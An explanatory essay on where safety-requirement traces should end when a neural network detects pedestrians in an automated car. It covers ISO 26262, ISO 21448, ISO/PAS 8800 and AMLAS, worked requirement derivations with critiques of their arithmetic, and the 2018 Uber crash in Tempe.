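# Where safety-requirement traces should end when a neural network does the perceiving in an automated car

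## Safety traces and why a neural network gives them no obvious end

Requirements traceability means recording how each requirement on a system connects to the reason for it, to what implements it, and to the evidence that the system meets it. Each recorded link is a *trace*. Car makers record traces because ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, requires it. Functional safety concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Traces connect the parts of the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. An assessor who doubts a claim in the safety case follows its traces to the last linked artefact, called the *endpoint*.

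For conventional software, engineers rarely dispute that a trace should end at a piece of source code and its reviews and tests. But automated cars commonly recognise pedestrians with deep neural networks, whose behaviour comes from example images rather than instructions an engineer wrote. In 2017, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán of the Swedish research institute RISE asked where the traces should end in such a car, in a two-page paper in the workshop volume *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, edited by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues.

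### From a pedestrian to a line of code

A car is driving itself through a town at 50 km/h when a person steps off the kerb ahead, and the car must stop. In an ISO 26262 project, engineers first consider this situation in the hazard analysis and risk assessment, a systematic search for what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle. One hazard they record is that the car does not brake for a person in its path.

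They then rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the people involved could avert the harm. An impact at 50 km/h can kill, people cross town streets all day, and nobody in this car is ready to take the wheel. All three ratings are the highest possible, so the hazard gets Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D. The levels set how rigorous the development must be, from A (least) to D (most). Below A, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

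The engineers derive a *safety goal*, the top-level safety requirement for the vehicle, from the hazard and refine it step by step. In the 2017 workshop volume, Sahar Kokaly of General Motors describes how safety goals lead to functional safety requirements, then to technical safety requirements that refer to particular components, and finally to separate requirements on software and hardware. The chain for the pedestrian might look as follows, with illustrative figures.

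| Level | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a person in its path |
| Safety goal (ASIL D) | The car shall not hit a crossing pedestrian through missing or late braking |
| Functional safety requirement | The car shall detect pedestrians in its path and stop before reaching them |
| Technical safety requirement, camera unit | The camera unit shall report each pedestrian within 50 m, in at most 200 ms |
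| Technical safety requirement, braking | The brakes shall respond to a request in at most 100 ms |
| Software safety requirement | The brake function shall send a request when a reported pedestrian is less than 2.0 s away |
| Code unit | `if pedestrian_reported and time_to_collision < 2.0: request_brake()` |
| Unit test | At 1.9 s the function sends a request; at 2.1 s it does not |

An assessor can start at the bottom and ask why the code contains the number 2.0. The trace leads up to the software requirement and then to the stopping distance, from which the assessor can recompute the number. At 50 km/h the car covers about 28 metres in two seconds. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes about 12 metres, and the two delays in the table add about 4.

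For the camera requirement, no row of the table shows code that recognises a pedestrian, because a neural network does that work. The requirement on the camera unit is an *allocated safety requirement*, meaning one that the system design assigns to the learned component. It has the same source and ASIL as the braking requirement, and an assessor will want to trace it down in the same way.

Part 8, clause 6 of ISO 26262 requires every safety requirement to be traceable to its source one level up, to the requirements that refine it or the design that realises it, and to its verification. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* explains, clause by clause, how the chip maker's process for conventional car software satisfies the standard. In that process, developers give each requirement a unique identifier and link it in both directions to the claims in the software architecture from which it comes.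 They also link each requirement to a document that explains how the design satisfies it, and each unit test to the requirement it tests.

NVIDIA makes an exception for code that a theorem prover has shown to satisfy a formally stated requirement. It does not require the tests or the links to the design for such code, because it considers the remaining risk too small to justify them. This is sensible, but it is hard to see how a pedestrian detector could qualify, because nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

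Traces also have uses beyond compliance. Kokaly is interested in them because they show engineers which parts of the safety case they have to revisit when they alter a component. In the same volume, Patrick Mäder describes an experiment in which 71 people repeated real programming tasks on two software projects, with traces for half of the tasks. They worked 24% faster on average with traces and produced 50% more correct solutions.

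### What ISO 26262 requires of a code unit

Part 6 of the standard covers software. ISO lists its stages, which run from specifying software safety requirements through architecture, unit design and unit verification to testing the embedded software. Three activities in unit verification matter most for where a trace ends.

Code review can be a walk-through with colleagues or a formal inspection against a checklist, depending on the ASIL. NVIDIA has someone other than the code's author do the review.

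Testers then derive tests from the requirements. Trying every input would be impossible even for the brake function above, so they divide the inputs into classes that the code should treat alike and test a few values from each, especially near the boundaries. That is why the table has tests at 1.9 and 2.1 seconds.

Finally, a tool measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. Statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once, according to the test-tool vendor Parasoft. Decision coverage means that every decision has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires tests in which each part of a decision changes the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for the brake function: one with a reported pedestrian who is near, one with a reported pedestrian who is far, and one with a short time to collision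 but no reported pedestrian. NVIDIA uses statement coverage at ASIL A, statement and decision coverage at B and C, and statement coverage with MC/DC at D. This is NVIDIA's own rule for meeting the standard, and other companies may use different rules.

Engineers also use coverage to find code that doesn't trace back to any requirement. Suppose a developer added a branch during test-track trials that suppresses braking while a diagnostic cable is plugged in, and then forgot about it. No requirement mentions the cable, so no requirement-based test runs the branch, and the coverage report shows the unexecuted lines. If an engineer can't trace those lines to a requirement, either the team forgot to write one or the code should not be there. NVIDIA relies on this check, together with manual inspection, to find unintended functionality in code that it has not formally proved.

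High coverage does not prove that code is correct. Every test of the brake function can pass, and every line can run, even if the requirement should have said three seconds rather than two. A handful of tests is persuasive because a reviewer has also read the code. A reviewer who has seen `time_to_collision < 2.0` knows that the untested value of 1.4 will give the same result as the tested value of 1.9.

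### How training produces a pedestrian detector

A detector network takes the pixel values of a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a score for how strongly the image suggests a person at that spot. It computes these in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by other numbers, called *weights*, sums the products and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Engineers choose the number and arrangement of the layers, usually by adapting a well-known design through trial and error, but they do not choose the weights.

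Training does that. People first draw boxes by hand around the pedestrians in a large collection of images. The network starts with weights that are more or less random, so its first boxes are worthless. A formula called the loss, L, measures how far they are from the hand-drawn ones. The training program then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

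w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w is the set of all the weights, ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this step on successive batches of images, often many thousands of times. Once the results on images outside the training set stop improving, the engineers freeze the weights and install them in the car. Conventional code, called the *inference software*, loads the weights and does the arithmetic for each new camera image.

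The routine of Part 6 breaks down for a neural network because nobody ever writes down what a pedestrian looks like. A reviewer can read the inference software and check that it multiplies and adds correctly, but the same software could run a network that detects parking signs. Everything specific to pedestrians is in the weights, and a large network has hundreds of millions of them. A reviewer who finds the value 0.0173 in the thirty-first layer cannot tell whether it is right, because no requirement mentions it and the same weight may contribute to detecting people, cyclists and lamp posts. The team can record a trace from the allocated safety requirement to the weight file as a whole, but that link gives an assessor nothing to check.

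Coverage fails differently, because it is far too easy to achieve. The layers perform the same arithmetic on every image, so a single photograph of an empty car park runs nearly all of their code. (Some code after the last layer, which sorts and merges boxes, may need an image with people in it.) Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would hardly change the coverage of the layers, although it would leave the car unable to detect pedestrians.

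Engineers also lose the ability to use traces in reverse to find unintended functionality. If nearly everyone in the training images is walking on a zebra crossing, training may produce a detector that depends partly on the stripes and does worse where there are none. This dependence is as much unintended functionality as the forgotten branch for the diagnostic cable, and it is more dangerous, but engineers can't find it by looking for unexecuted lines of code.

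Requirement-based testing is still possible, but it provides weaker evidence. Testers can show the network images of pedestrians and count how many pedestrians it detects, but they can't extend the results to untested inputs as they could for the brake function by reading its code. They can group images by distance or lighting, but nothing guarantees that the network treats all images in a group alike. Adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause a wrong classification, show that a change too small for a person to notice can cause the network to misclassify an image.

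### What practitioners in Sweden made of the standard

RISE held a series of workshops with Volvo's truck and car companies and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. One question was whether ISO 26262 could accommodate such a component. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six of the workshops, along with a literature review and a survey. A journal version followed in 2019.

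The organisers used a simple shared example, a camera that detects animals on the road. Missing an animal risks a collision, and a false alarm risks sudden braking with another car close behind. The participants wanted a detector that avoided both errors, in dusk, rain and sun glare as well as in good light. They agreed that this depended on careful selection of training data, down to the position of the camera. The truck makers wondered how useful images taken from the height of a car would be for a truck.

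Their discussion of the standard left four questions open, including whether a neural network counts as a software unit or as a component. The distinction matters because the reviews and coverage measures described above apply to units. If the unit is the inference software alone, the team can satisfy the clause without learning anything about how the network perceives pedestrians. It is unclear how the team could satisfy the clause at all if the unit includes the weights.

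Another question was whether engineers could treat a misclassification like a hardware failure and apply the target failure rates that ISO 26262 sets for hardware. The analogy is probably poor, although both a network and a chip can go wrong without anyone being able to point to a faulty line of code. Random hardware faults occur largely independently of what is in front of the camera. A network with frozen weights, however, normally gives the same output for the same image, so its errors recur whenever similar images do. If it misses a person in one frame, it may well miss the same person in the next ten.

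The participants also asked what complete test coverage could mean for a network, and how much coverage would be enough. They asked which metrics should express the network's accuracy, and whether the requirements specification should set target values for those metrics, to be used later in verification.

Borg and colleagues concluded that parts of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 contradict the way engineers develop neural networks, and that resolving this would probably take new standards rather than amendments. The 2018 edition moved some clauses but still calls for reviews, requirement-based tests and structural coverage.

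The survey, from the summer of 2017, supports this. Of 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, 20 of them in automotive, 29 agreed that their organisations see the verification and validation of machine learning as particularly challenging, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared for it. The literature review found 64 relevant papers, but none of the solutions in them addressed how to specify requirements for a learning system, and a trace to a network has to begin with those requirements.

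This evidence is better for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are. Borg and colleagues describe the workshop part of their study as relevant to industry but ad hoc and hard to replicate. The survey respondents were people who answered invitations sent through the project's network and LinkedIn groups, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Still, the four questions don't depend on the survey, because they follow from the text of the standard and the nature of the technology.

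### The 2017 question and its candidate endpoints

Borg, Englund and Durán had framed the difficulty as one of traceability while this project was getting under way. If the traces from a requirement such as stopping for crossing pedestrians lead to a deep learning component, they asked, how does the manufacturer justify the claim that the car is reasonably safe and ready for certification? Should the links go into the network and point at specific parts of it? Or should they go to the examples that engineers used to train it, such as a million images of pedestrians crossing in various kinds of traffic? They named three places where the traces might end:

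1. In a "safety cage" around the opaque deep learning component. This is a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks the network's input or output while the car is driving and can override it. Engineers can write it as conventional code, which gives the trace a familiar ending, although that code is not what recognises the pedestrian.
2. Inside a human-interpretable model of the deep neural network. The trace would then reach the thing that does the recognising, provided that someone can produce such a model and show that it is faithful to the network.
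3. In the examples used to train and test the deep learning model. These are concrete, and an engineer can look at them one by one. But an image of a pedestrian in the training set does not guarantee that the network will detect that pedestrian, let alone the next one.

The paper contains a research plan, not results, and it leaves all three options for future work without choosing between them. The larger group behind *Safely Entering the Deep* later chose the safety cage, partly because the workshop participants encouraged it.

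The third item on the list covers both data and test results. Test images, like training images, are data. Test results are measurements of what the network did with those images, for instance that it found 970 out of 1,000 pedestrians. An assessor can accept the images as a fair sample of the road and still reject the car because of the results. The sections below therefore treat test results as a fourth candidate for the endpoint, separate from the data.

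### Standards and guidance since then

When the Swedish group wrote its paper, a standard on hazards that arise without any fault was still in preparation, and the group had not seen its contents. It is now ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera or a programming error. But a detector can also miss a pedestrian when the camera works and the software runs as its developers intended. ISO 21448 calls a hazardous limit of the intended function a *functional insufficiency*, and a circumstance on the road that turns it into hazardous behaviour a *triggering condition*. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, gives the example of a machine learning model that fails to detect an animal on the road, where the animal's presence is the triggering condition that exposes the insufficiency. The standard applies where safety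 depends on awareness of the surroundings that comes from sensors and algorithms, which includes emergency braking and driving automation at levels 1 to 5. Most of what can go wrong with a pedestrian detector is a functional insufficiency rather than a malfunction, so a trace that covers only ISO 26262 will miss it.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI. It adapts ISO 26262 to AI systems that malfunction and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies, so it is partly the new standard that Borg and colleagues wanted and partly the amendment they doubted. It has clauses on deriving requirements, on data and on verification. It also has an annex on identifying software units in systems based on neural networks, the first thing the workshop participants had been unsure about. ISO considers the applications too varied,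 and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements on process or product, so the document sets out principles from which each project builds its own assurance argument. This gives each project a good deal of freedom to decide where its traces end.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which is less settled than a full International Standard, and ISO is working on its replacement. In March 2026 ISO received a proposal for an International Standard in several parts and abandoned a plan to issue *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* as a Publicly Available Specification. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Both are at an early stage, so a development project that starts now has to work from the 2024 text of ISO/PAS 8800. The German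 standards body DIN says a companion report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been in preparation since June 2026.

The University of York's 2021 method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), is more detailed and is not specific to cars. It has six stages: scoping the assurance of the learned component, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying the model, and deploying it in the larger system. Each stage produces artefacts that a trace can reach and part of the argument for the safety case. The team starts with the allocated safety requirement, which it must restate in terms that it can measure on a trained model.

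## Turning "stop for pedestrians" into a testable requirement

The restated requirement is the *ML safety requirement*, for example a minimum share of pedestrians that the model must detect. Meeting it has to keep the car from hitting people, which isn't guaranteed, because a model can score well on a measure that has little to do with collisions.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) summarises the ISO/PAS 8800 rules for this step and applies them to a road-sign detector. Each AI safety requirement must trace to a safety requirement allocated to the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario, a possible cause of a functional insufficiency or a triggering condition. "Detect pedestrians from 50 metres" would trace to the allocated requirement to stop for them. "Detect pedestrians against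 a low sun" would trace to glare, a triggering condition that the team might have discovered on a test track.

The developers must also justify each step by showing that the refined requirement is a reasonable way to achieve the allocated one or to deal with the insufficiency. If the model does not fully meet a requirement, or meets it only in part of its input space, they must tell the team responsible for the surrounding system. That team could then, for example, lower the car's speed in fog.

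Justification is the hardest of these duties to fulfil. A link in a requirements database shows only that someone connected two entries. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, argue that engineers must also explain why meeting the lower-level requirement is enough to meet the higher-level one. In their literature survey, they found little work that attempts this systematically for learned components.

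### From stopping distance to frames

A pedestrian example with its reasons written out comes from Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They start from the vehicle-level requirement that the car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derive three performance requirements on the object detector:

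- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or close to it.
- It should not miss a pedestrian in more than 1 in 5 frames.
- It shall place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position.

The limit is 1 in 5 because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. Gauerhof and colleagues consider 50 cm a sufficient safety margin. They chose 50 metres as the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h if it loses about 20 km/h each second. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses the same 50-metre requirement as an example.

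The reason for the 50 metres is written down, so anyone can check it, and it contains an error. The car takes three seconds to stop and averages 30 km/h while braking, so it needs 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking. The error is on the safe side, since the extra 25 metres give the system 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and decide. An assessor who had only the number 50 and a link to the vehicle requirement could not have found an error in either direction.

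The same calculation works for the car in the previous section, which travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. Suppose that 0.5 seconds pass between detection and braking, and that the car then brakes at 6 m/s², less than the 8 m/s² of hard braking on a good surface. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 6) ≈ 7 + 16 = 23 m

If the detector can see the pedestrian from 50 metres, the car has 27 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.9 seconds. At 10 frames per second, that allows about 19 attempts to detect the pedestrian.

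Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all 19 frames would be 0.07¹⁹, or about 10⁻²². A fleet of a billion cars, each meeting a thousand pedestrians a day, would then average more than 20 million years between such failures, so even a mediocre detector would be more than good enough.

The reasoning fails because consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so misses tend to recur. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is dressed and lit in a way that makes the detector miss them in every frame. The probability of missing a pedestrian completely is then at least 10⁻⁴, 18 orders of magnitude higher than the result calculated above. The average miss rate rises only from 7.00% to 7.01%, a change that no realistic test of single frames would reveal.

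The team therefore needs a requirement on whole encounters as well as one on the miss rate per frame. For example, it could require that, in a stated share of approaches, the detector shall report the pedestrian before the car comes within 23 metres. Each known triggering condition, such as dark clothing at dusk, also needs its own requirement. The 1-in-5 rule might help, but it is ambiguous. It rules out long runs of misses if it allows at most one miss in any five consecutive frames, but not if it only limits the overall miss rate to 20%.

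In aviation, Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, confronts the independence problem openly. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to fail to confirm a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The component looks at 12 images and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least 6, so it fails when it misses 7 or more. With a miss probability p per image and independent images, the probability of failure is

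P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

Pai concedes that the images come from one video and are therefore not independent, but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, which testers must verify on realistic, correlated image sequences. This is only half convincing. A detector that misses 10% of signs in every image, and never misses the others, would exactly meet the required miss rate of 0.1 per image. But it would fail on one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Pai's approach is safe only if testers also check the original requirement on whole encounters with a sign.

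### From failures per hour to recall and precision

The most detailed published chain of requirements for a car is about lane markings rather than pedestrians. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) consider a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s. A network finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker estimates the car's position in the lane, and a controller steers.

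| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The estimated lateral position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row; the permitted failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 s |
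| ML component | Limits on position error, false detections, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
| Model | Accuracy at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; mean squared error of detected markings below 0.66 m |

*Recall* is the share of real markings that the model detects, and *precision* is the share of its detections that are real. *Accuracy* is the share of all its outputs that are correct, including those where it correctly reports no marking. Shahbeigi and colleagues identify the paragraph that justifies each link from the perception level downwards. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for this form of trace, which also lets a reader recompute the numbers.

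The component must not go 94 consecutive frames without reporting a marking, which corresponds to the tracker's 0.94 seconds if the camera delivers 100 frames per second. Shahbeigi and colleagues conclude that the acceptable probability of a frame without a detection is at most 0.798. Over 94 frames, that gives 0.798⁹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the failure probability they allow for a run of frames. This calculation assumes that frames are independent, but the car travels 29 metres in 0.94 seconds, and a single stretch of worn paint can easily be longer than that.

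For the accuracy requirement, they do allow for correlation between errors. They assume that errors become more likely as a run continues, with a growth factor of 1.05, and that the probability of an error lasting 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The model may therefore be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, so its accuracy must be at least 0.973. If frames were independent, the same limit would allow the model to be wrong in 86% of them. The result depends almost entirely on the correlation assumption, and the only support given for that assumption is that it is "conservative".

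The published bound is also mathematically doubtful. Multiplying 143 error probabilities, starting at 0.027 and each 5% larger than the one before, reproduces it. But these values exceed 1, the maximum for a probability, from the 76th frame on and reach about 28 by the end. The units are also a problem. If 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the limit for one run of 143 frames, an hour at 100 frames per second contains about 2,500 such runs, and their combined total could be about 300 times the 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour from the perception level.

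Shahbeigi and colleagues then lower the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, which lets the model make about four times as many errors. They justify this in one sentence, saying they balanced the calculated bound against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". They don't name the mitigations or estimate how much risk each one removes. Engineers can legitimately relax a requirement when another component compensates, and those following the AMLAS guidance should take redundancy into account when they allocate requirements. But each mitigation then needs its own requirement and trace, or nobody will notice when a later design drops it.

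The relaxed figure has no effect, because a model with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 makes at most 9.5 errors per 100 outputs, so its accuracy is at least 0.905 whatever the mix of images. The recall and precision limits are harder to reconcile with the stricter figure. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated these limits from the 2.7% error limit, but a model that only just meets them stays within 2.7% only if fewer than about 29% of the frames contain a marking, and nearly all highway frames should contain one.

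The position requirement states its limit on mean squared error in metres, but the unit should be square metres. If the intention is a typical error of 0.66 m, the limit should be about 0.44 m². Even then, an average is the wrong kind of limit, because the perception requirement restricts how long a large error may last. A model that places the marking perfectly in 90% of frames and is 2 m off in the rest has a mean squared error of 0.4 m² and passes, even if all the bad frames are consecutive.

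Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to later work, so some of these steps may have better reasons than the short paper gives. They also write that developers must eliminate systematic failures rather than assign them a probability, because such a failure can persist with certainty until someone fixes it. Any reproducible failure in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and the team must then go back through the safety process.

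To look for such failures, the team divides the operational design domain into sub-domains, such as sun and rain, and requires the model to meet its performance requirements in each. Together the sub-domains must cover every condition that matters to the model. The team also records which attributes it left out as irrelevant, so that an assessor can question the choice. Testing each sub-domain separately probably does more for safety than specifying recall to a third decimal place, because a model that fails in rain can no longer pass by doing well in sun.

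### Three stop-sign requirements in one number

Hawkins's example for BSI shows how a derivation can lose information at the last step. The vehicle-level analysis gives a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs the car expects to meet turns this into a probability of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the logic of the decision component determine how many frames need a detection, and the braking distance determines how early. Hawkins doesn't give the intermediate numbers. The result is three safety requirements, here in shortened form:

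- **SR1:** the component shall detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** it shall place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 needs rewording before it is tested. It presumably means that at least 99% of frames without a sign shall contain no false detections, but it could also mean that only a false-alarm rate above 99% is forbidden. Even on the stricter reading, a camera running at 10 frames per second could produce a false detection every ten seconds on average, so a later component would have to filter them out.

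Hawkins combines all three into one ML safety requirement, MLR1, which sets a minimum *mean average precision* of 0.90 for detecting stop signs. To calculate average precision, testers vary the score above which they accept a detection. With a lower threshold, the detector usually finds more signs but also reports more false ones. Testers record the precision at each level of recall and average it over recall from 0 to 1. Mean average precision is the mean of these averages over several object classes or several standards for a correct box. A box counts as correct if its *intersection over union* with the hand-drawn box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, is high enough.

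A detector can satisfy MLR1 with an average precision of 0.90 and still violate at least one of the requirements from which Hawkins derived it. One detector might find 90% of the signs with no false alarms and never find the rest. Its average precision is 0.90, but it violates SR1, which requires it to find 95%. Another might find every sign, with one false box in every ten at any threshold. Its average precision is also 0.90, and it meets the detection rate in SR1. But if half of the test images contain one sign each and the false boxes are all in the other half, it raises about 11 false alarms per 100 sign-free images, where SR2 presumably allows one.

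A detection can also pass the usual overlap test and still give too large an error in position. Suppose a detector draws a box around a sign 80 metres away, correctly centred but 10% too small in each direction. The intersection over union is 0.81, well above the commonly used threshold of 0.5. But if the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place the sign about 9 metres too far away, and SR3 allows an error of only 1.2 metres.

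Hawkins warns that using a composite metric requires understanding how its parts combine. He writes that to validate MLR1, the team must calculate distances from the video images and show that an overlap that violates the metric also violates SR3. But the team needs to show the converse, that every detection that violates SR3 also counts as an error under the metric. Otherwise, a model can pass MLR1 while placing signs in dangerously wrong positions.

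A robustness requirement, MLR2, extends MLR1 over ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The listed values give 1,728 combinations. MLR2 does not specify whether the model must reach 0.90 in every combination or only on average, and a model could reach that average while failing in fog at dusk.

The example is meant to illustrate a process, and its numbers don't come from a real car. Developers can easily avoid the loss of information by writing requirements with separate limits for misses, false alarms and position error, and tracing each limit to the hazard it controls. They can still use mean average precision to compare candidate models.

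### A chain from crashes to missed frames

Both derivations jump at the point where requirements on the car become requirements on the model. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the car supplier DENSO tried to replace that jump with a chain of explicit calculations. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, call their template the Integration Safety Case for Perception, or ISCaP. They illustrate it with a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h and detects it with a network that processes laser-scanner data. The argument runs from the top down:

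1. **Limit the crashes.** The top claim is an upper bound on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error, on the assumption that everything else in the car works as designed.
2. **Divide the bound among hazardous patterns.** Each pattern combines a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would make it dangerous. In the example, the scenario is a stopped car ahead and the error is failing to detect it. Part of the bound remains in reserve for patterns that the hazard analysis overlooked.
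3. **Split each pattern into three factors.** They are how often the scenario occurs, how often the dangerous errors occur in it, and how often those errors lead to a crash. The product is the pattern's share of the risk. A separate claim states that no other perception errors could cause a crash in this scenario.
4. **Separate the conditions that affect perception.** Crowded scenes, rain or unusual paint may raise the error rate without changing how the car drives. The team estimates the error rate under each condition and weights it by how often the condition occurs.
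5. **Convert sequences into frames.** A formula, which can differ between conditions, relates the probability of a dangerous sequence to the probability of an error in one frame.
6. **Measure the errors per frame.** Testers count only the errors that belong to the pattern, on test frames from the right scenario and condition, and add a margin for the limited size of the sample.

In the example, physics and simulation show that the car crashes in the worst case if braking stops for 0.48 seconds, which is 5 frames at 10 frames per second. The tracker keeps tracking a vehicle until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the stopped car at least 14 times during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames. The measured miss rate, with its margin, is at most 0.067 in normal scenes and 0.110 in crowded ones. If misses are independent, the probability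 of 14 or more is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in normal scenes and 2.1 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighting these probabilities by how common crowded scenes are gives 10⁻⁴ per approach.

Salay and colleagues assume an intersection every 500 metres, a stopped car at each one, and a crash whenever the dangerous sequence occurs. Their final bound is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that allows a crash about every 125 hours of driving. The real rate should be far lower, because the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, crowded scenes account for nearly nine-tenths of the total, mainly because there were only 67 test frames of them, which makes the margin wide. The raw miss rate was lower in crowded scenes than in normal ones.

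This chain is much better than linking "stop for the car ahead" directly to "recall above 0.9". Every number in it is part of a formula, so an engineer who changes the tracker's memory from 9 frames to 5 can recalculate what the detector must achieve. The metric at the end of the chain counts only dangerous errors, so missing a parked car in a side street lowers ordinary recall but does not affect the bound for a stopped car ahead.

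ISCaP still has the problem of dependent frames, because the conversion in step 5 assumes independent misses. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is wrong for unusual cars, since a detector that misses one once will probably keep missing it. They would use a different formula for such cars. If one stopped car in a thousand were invisible to the detector, the probability of a dangerous sequence would be at least 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the calculated value. A team can give such cars their own branch in step 4 only if it knows about them, so the argument depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for triggering conditions.

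### A requirement missing above the network

Deriving lower-level requirements soundly from the allocated requirement helps little if the allocated requirement itself has a gap. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the system classified her.

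| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
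| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. At 44 mph, the car needed less than 30 metres to stop once it braked at the system's limit of 7 m/s². It would easily have met a requirement to detect any obstacle from 50 metres.

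The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Developers have to expect some misclassification, but other parts of the design made these errors fatal. The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing path from her speed, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

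When the system finally recognised the emergency, it deliberately delayed braking for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms and relied on the operator to intervene. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision without exceeding its braking limit, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

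Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the Uber crash as a notable failure of safety requirements. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The two accounts are compatible because the design made the operator the main protection in an emergency. Under the AMLAS guidance, engineers should consider such human contributions, including people's tendency to trust automation too much, when they allocate requirements to a learned component.

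Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed between intersections, and their training covered jaywalkers. Yet the NTSB found that the system's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Under the ISO/PAS 8800 rule, "pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk" would be a critical scenario, and a search for scenarios with no requirement traced to them would have exposed the omission. The search has to start from the scenarios. Following traces upwards from the detector's requirements would not have found the omission, because every existing requirement could have had a valid parent.

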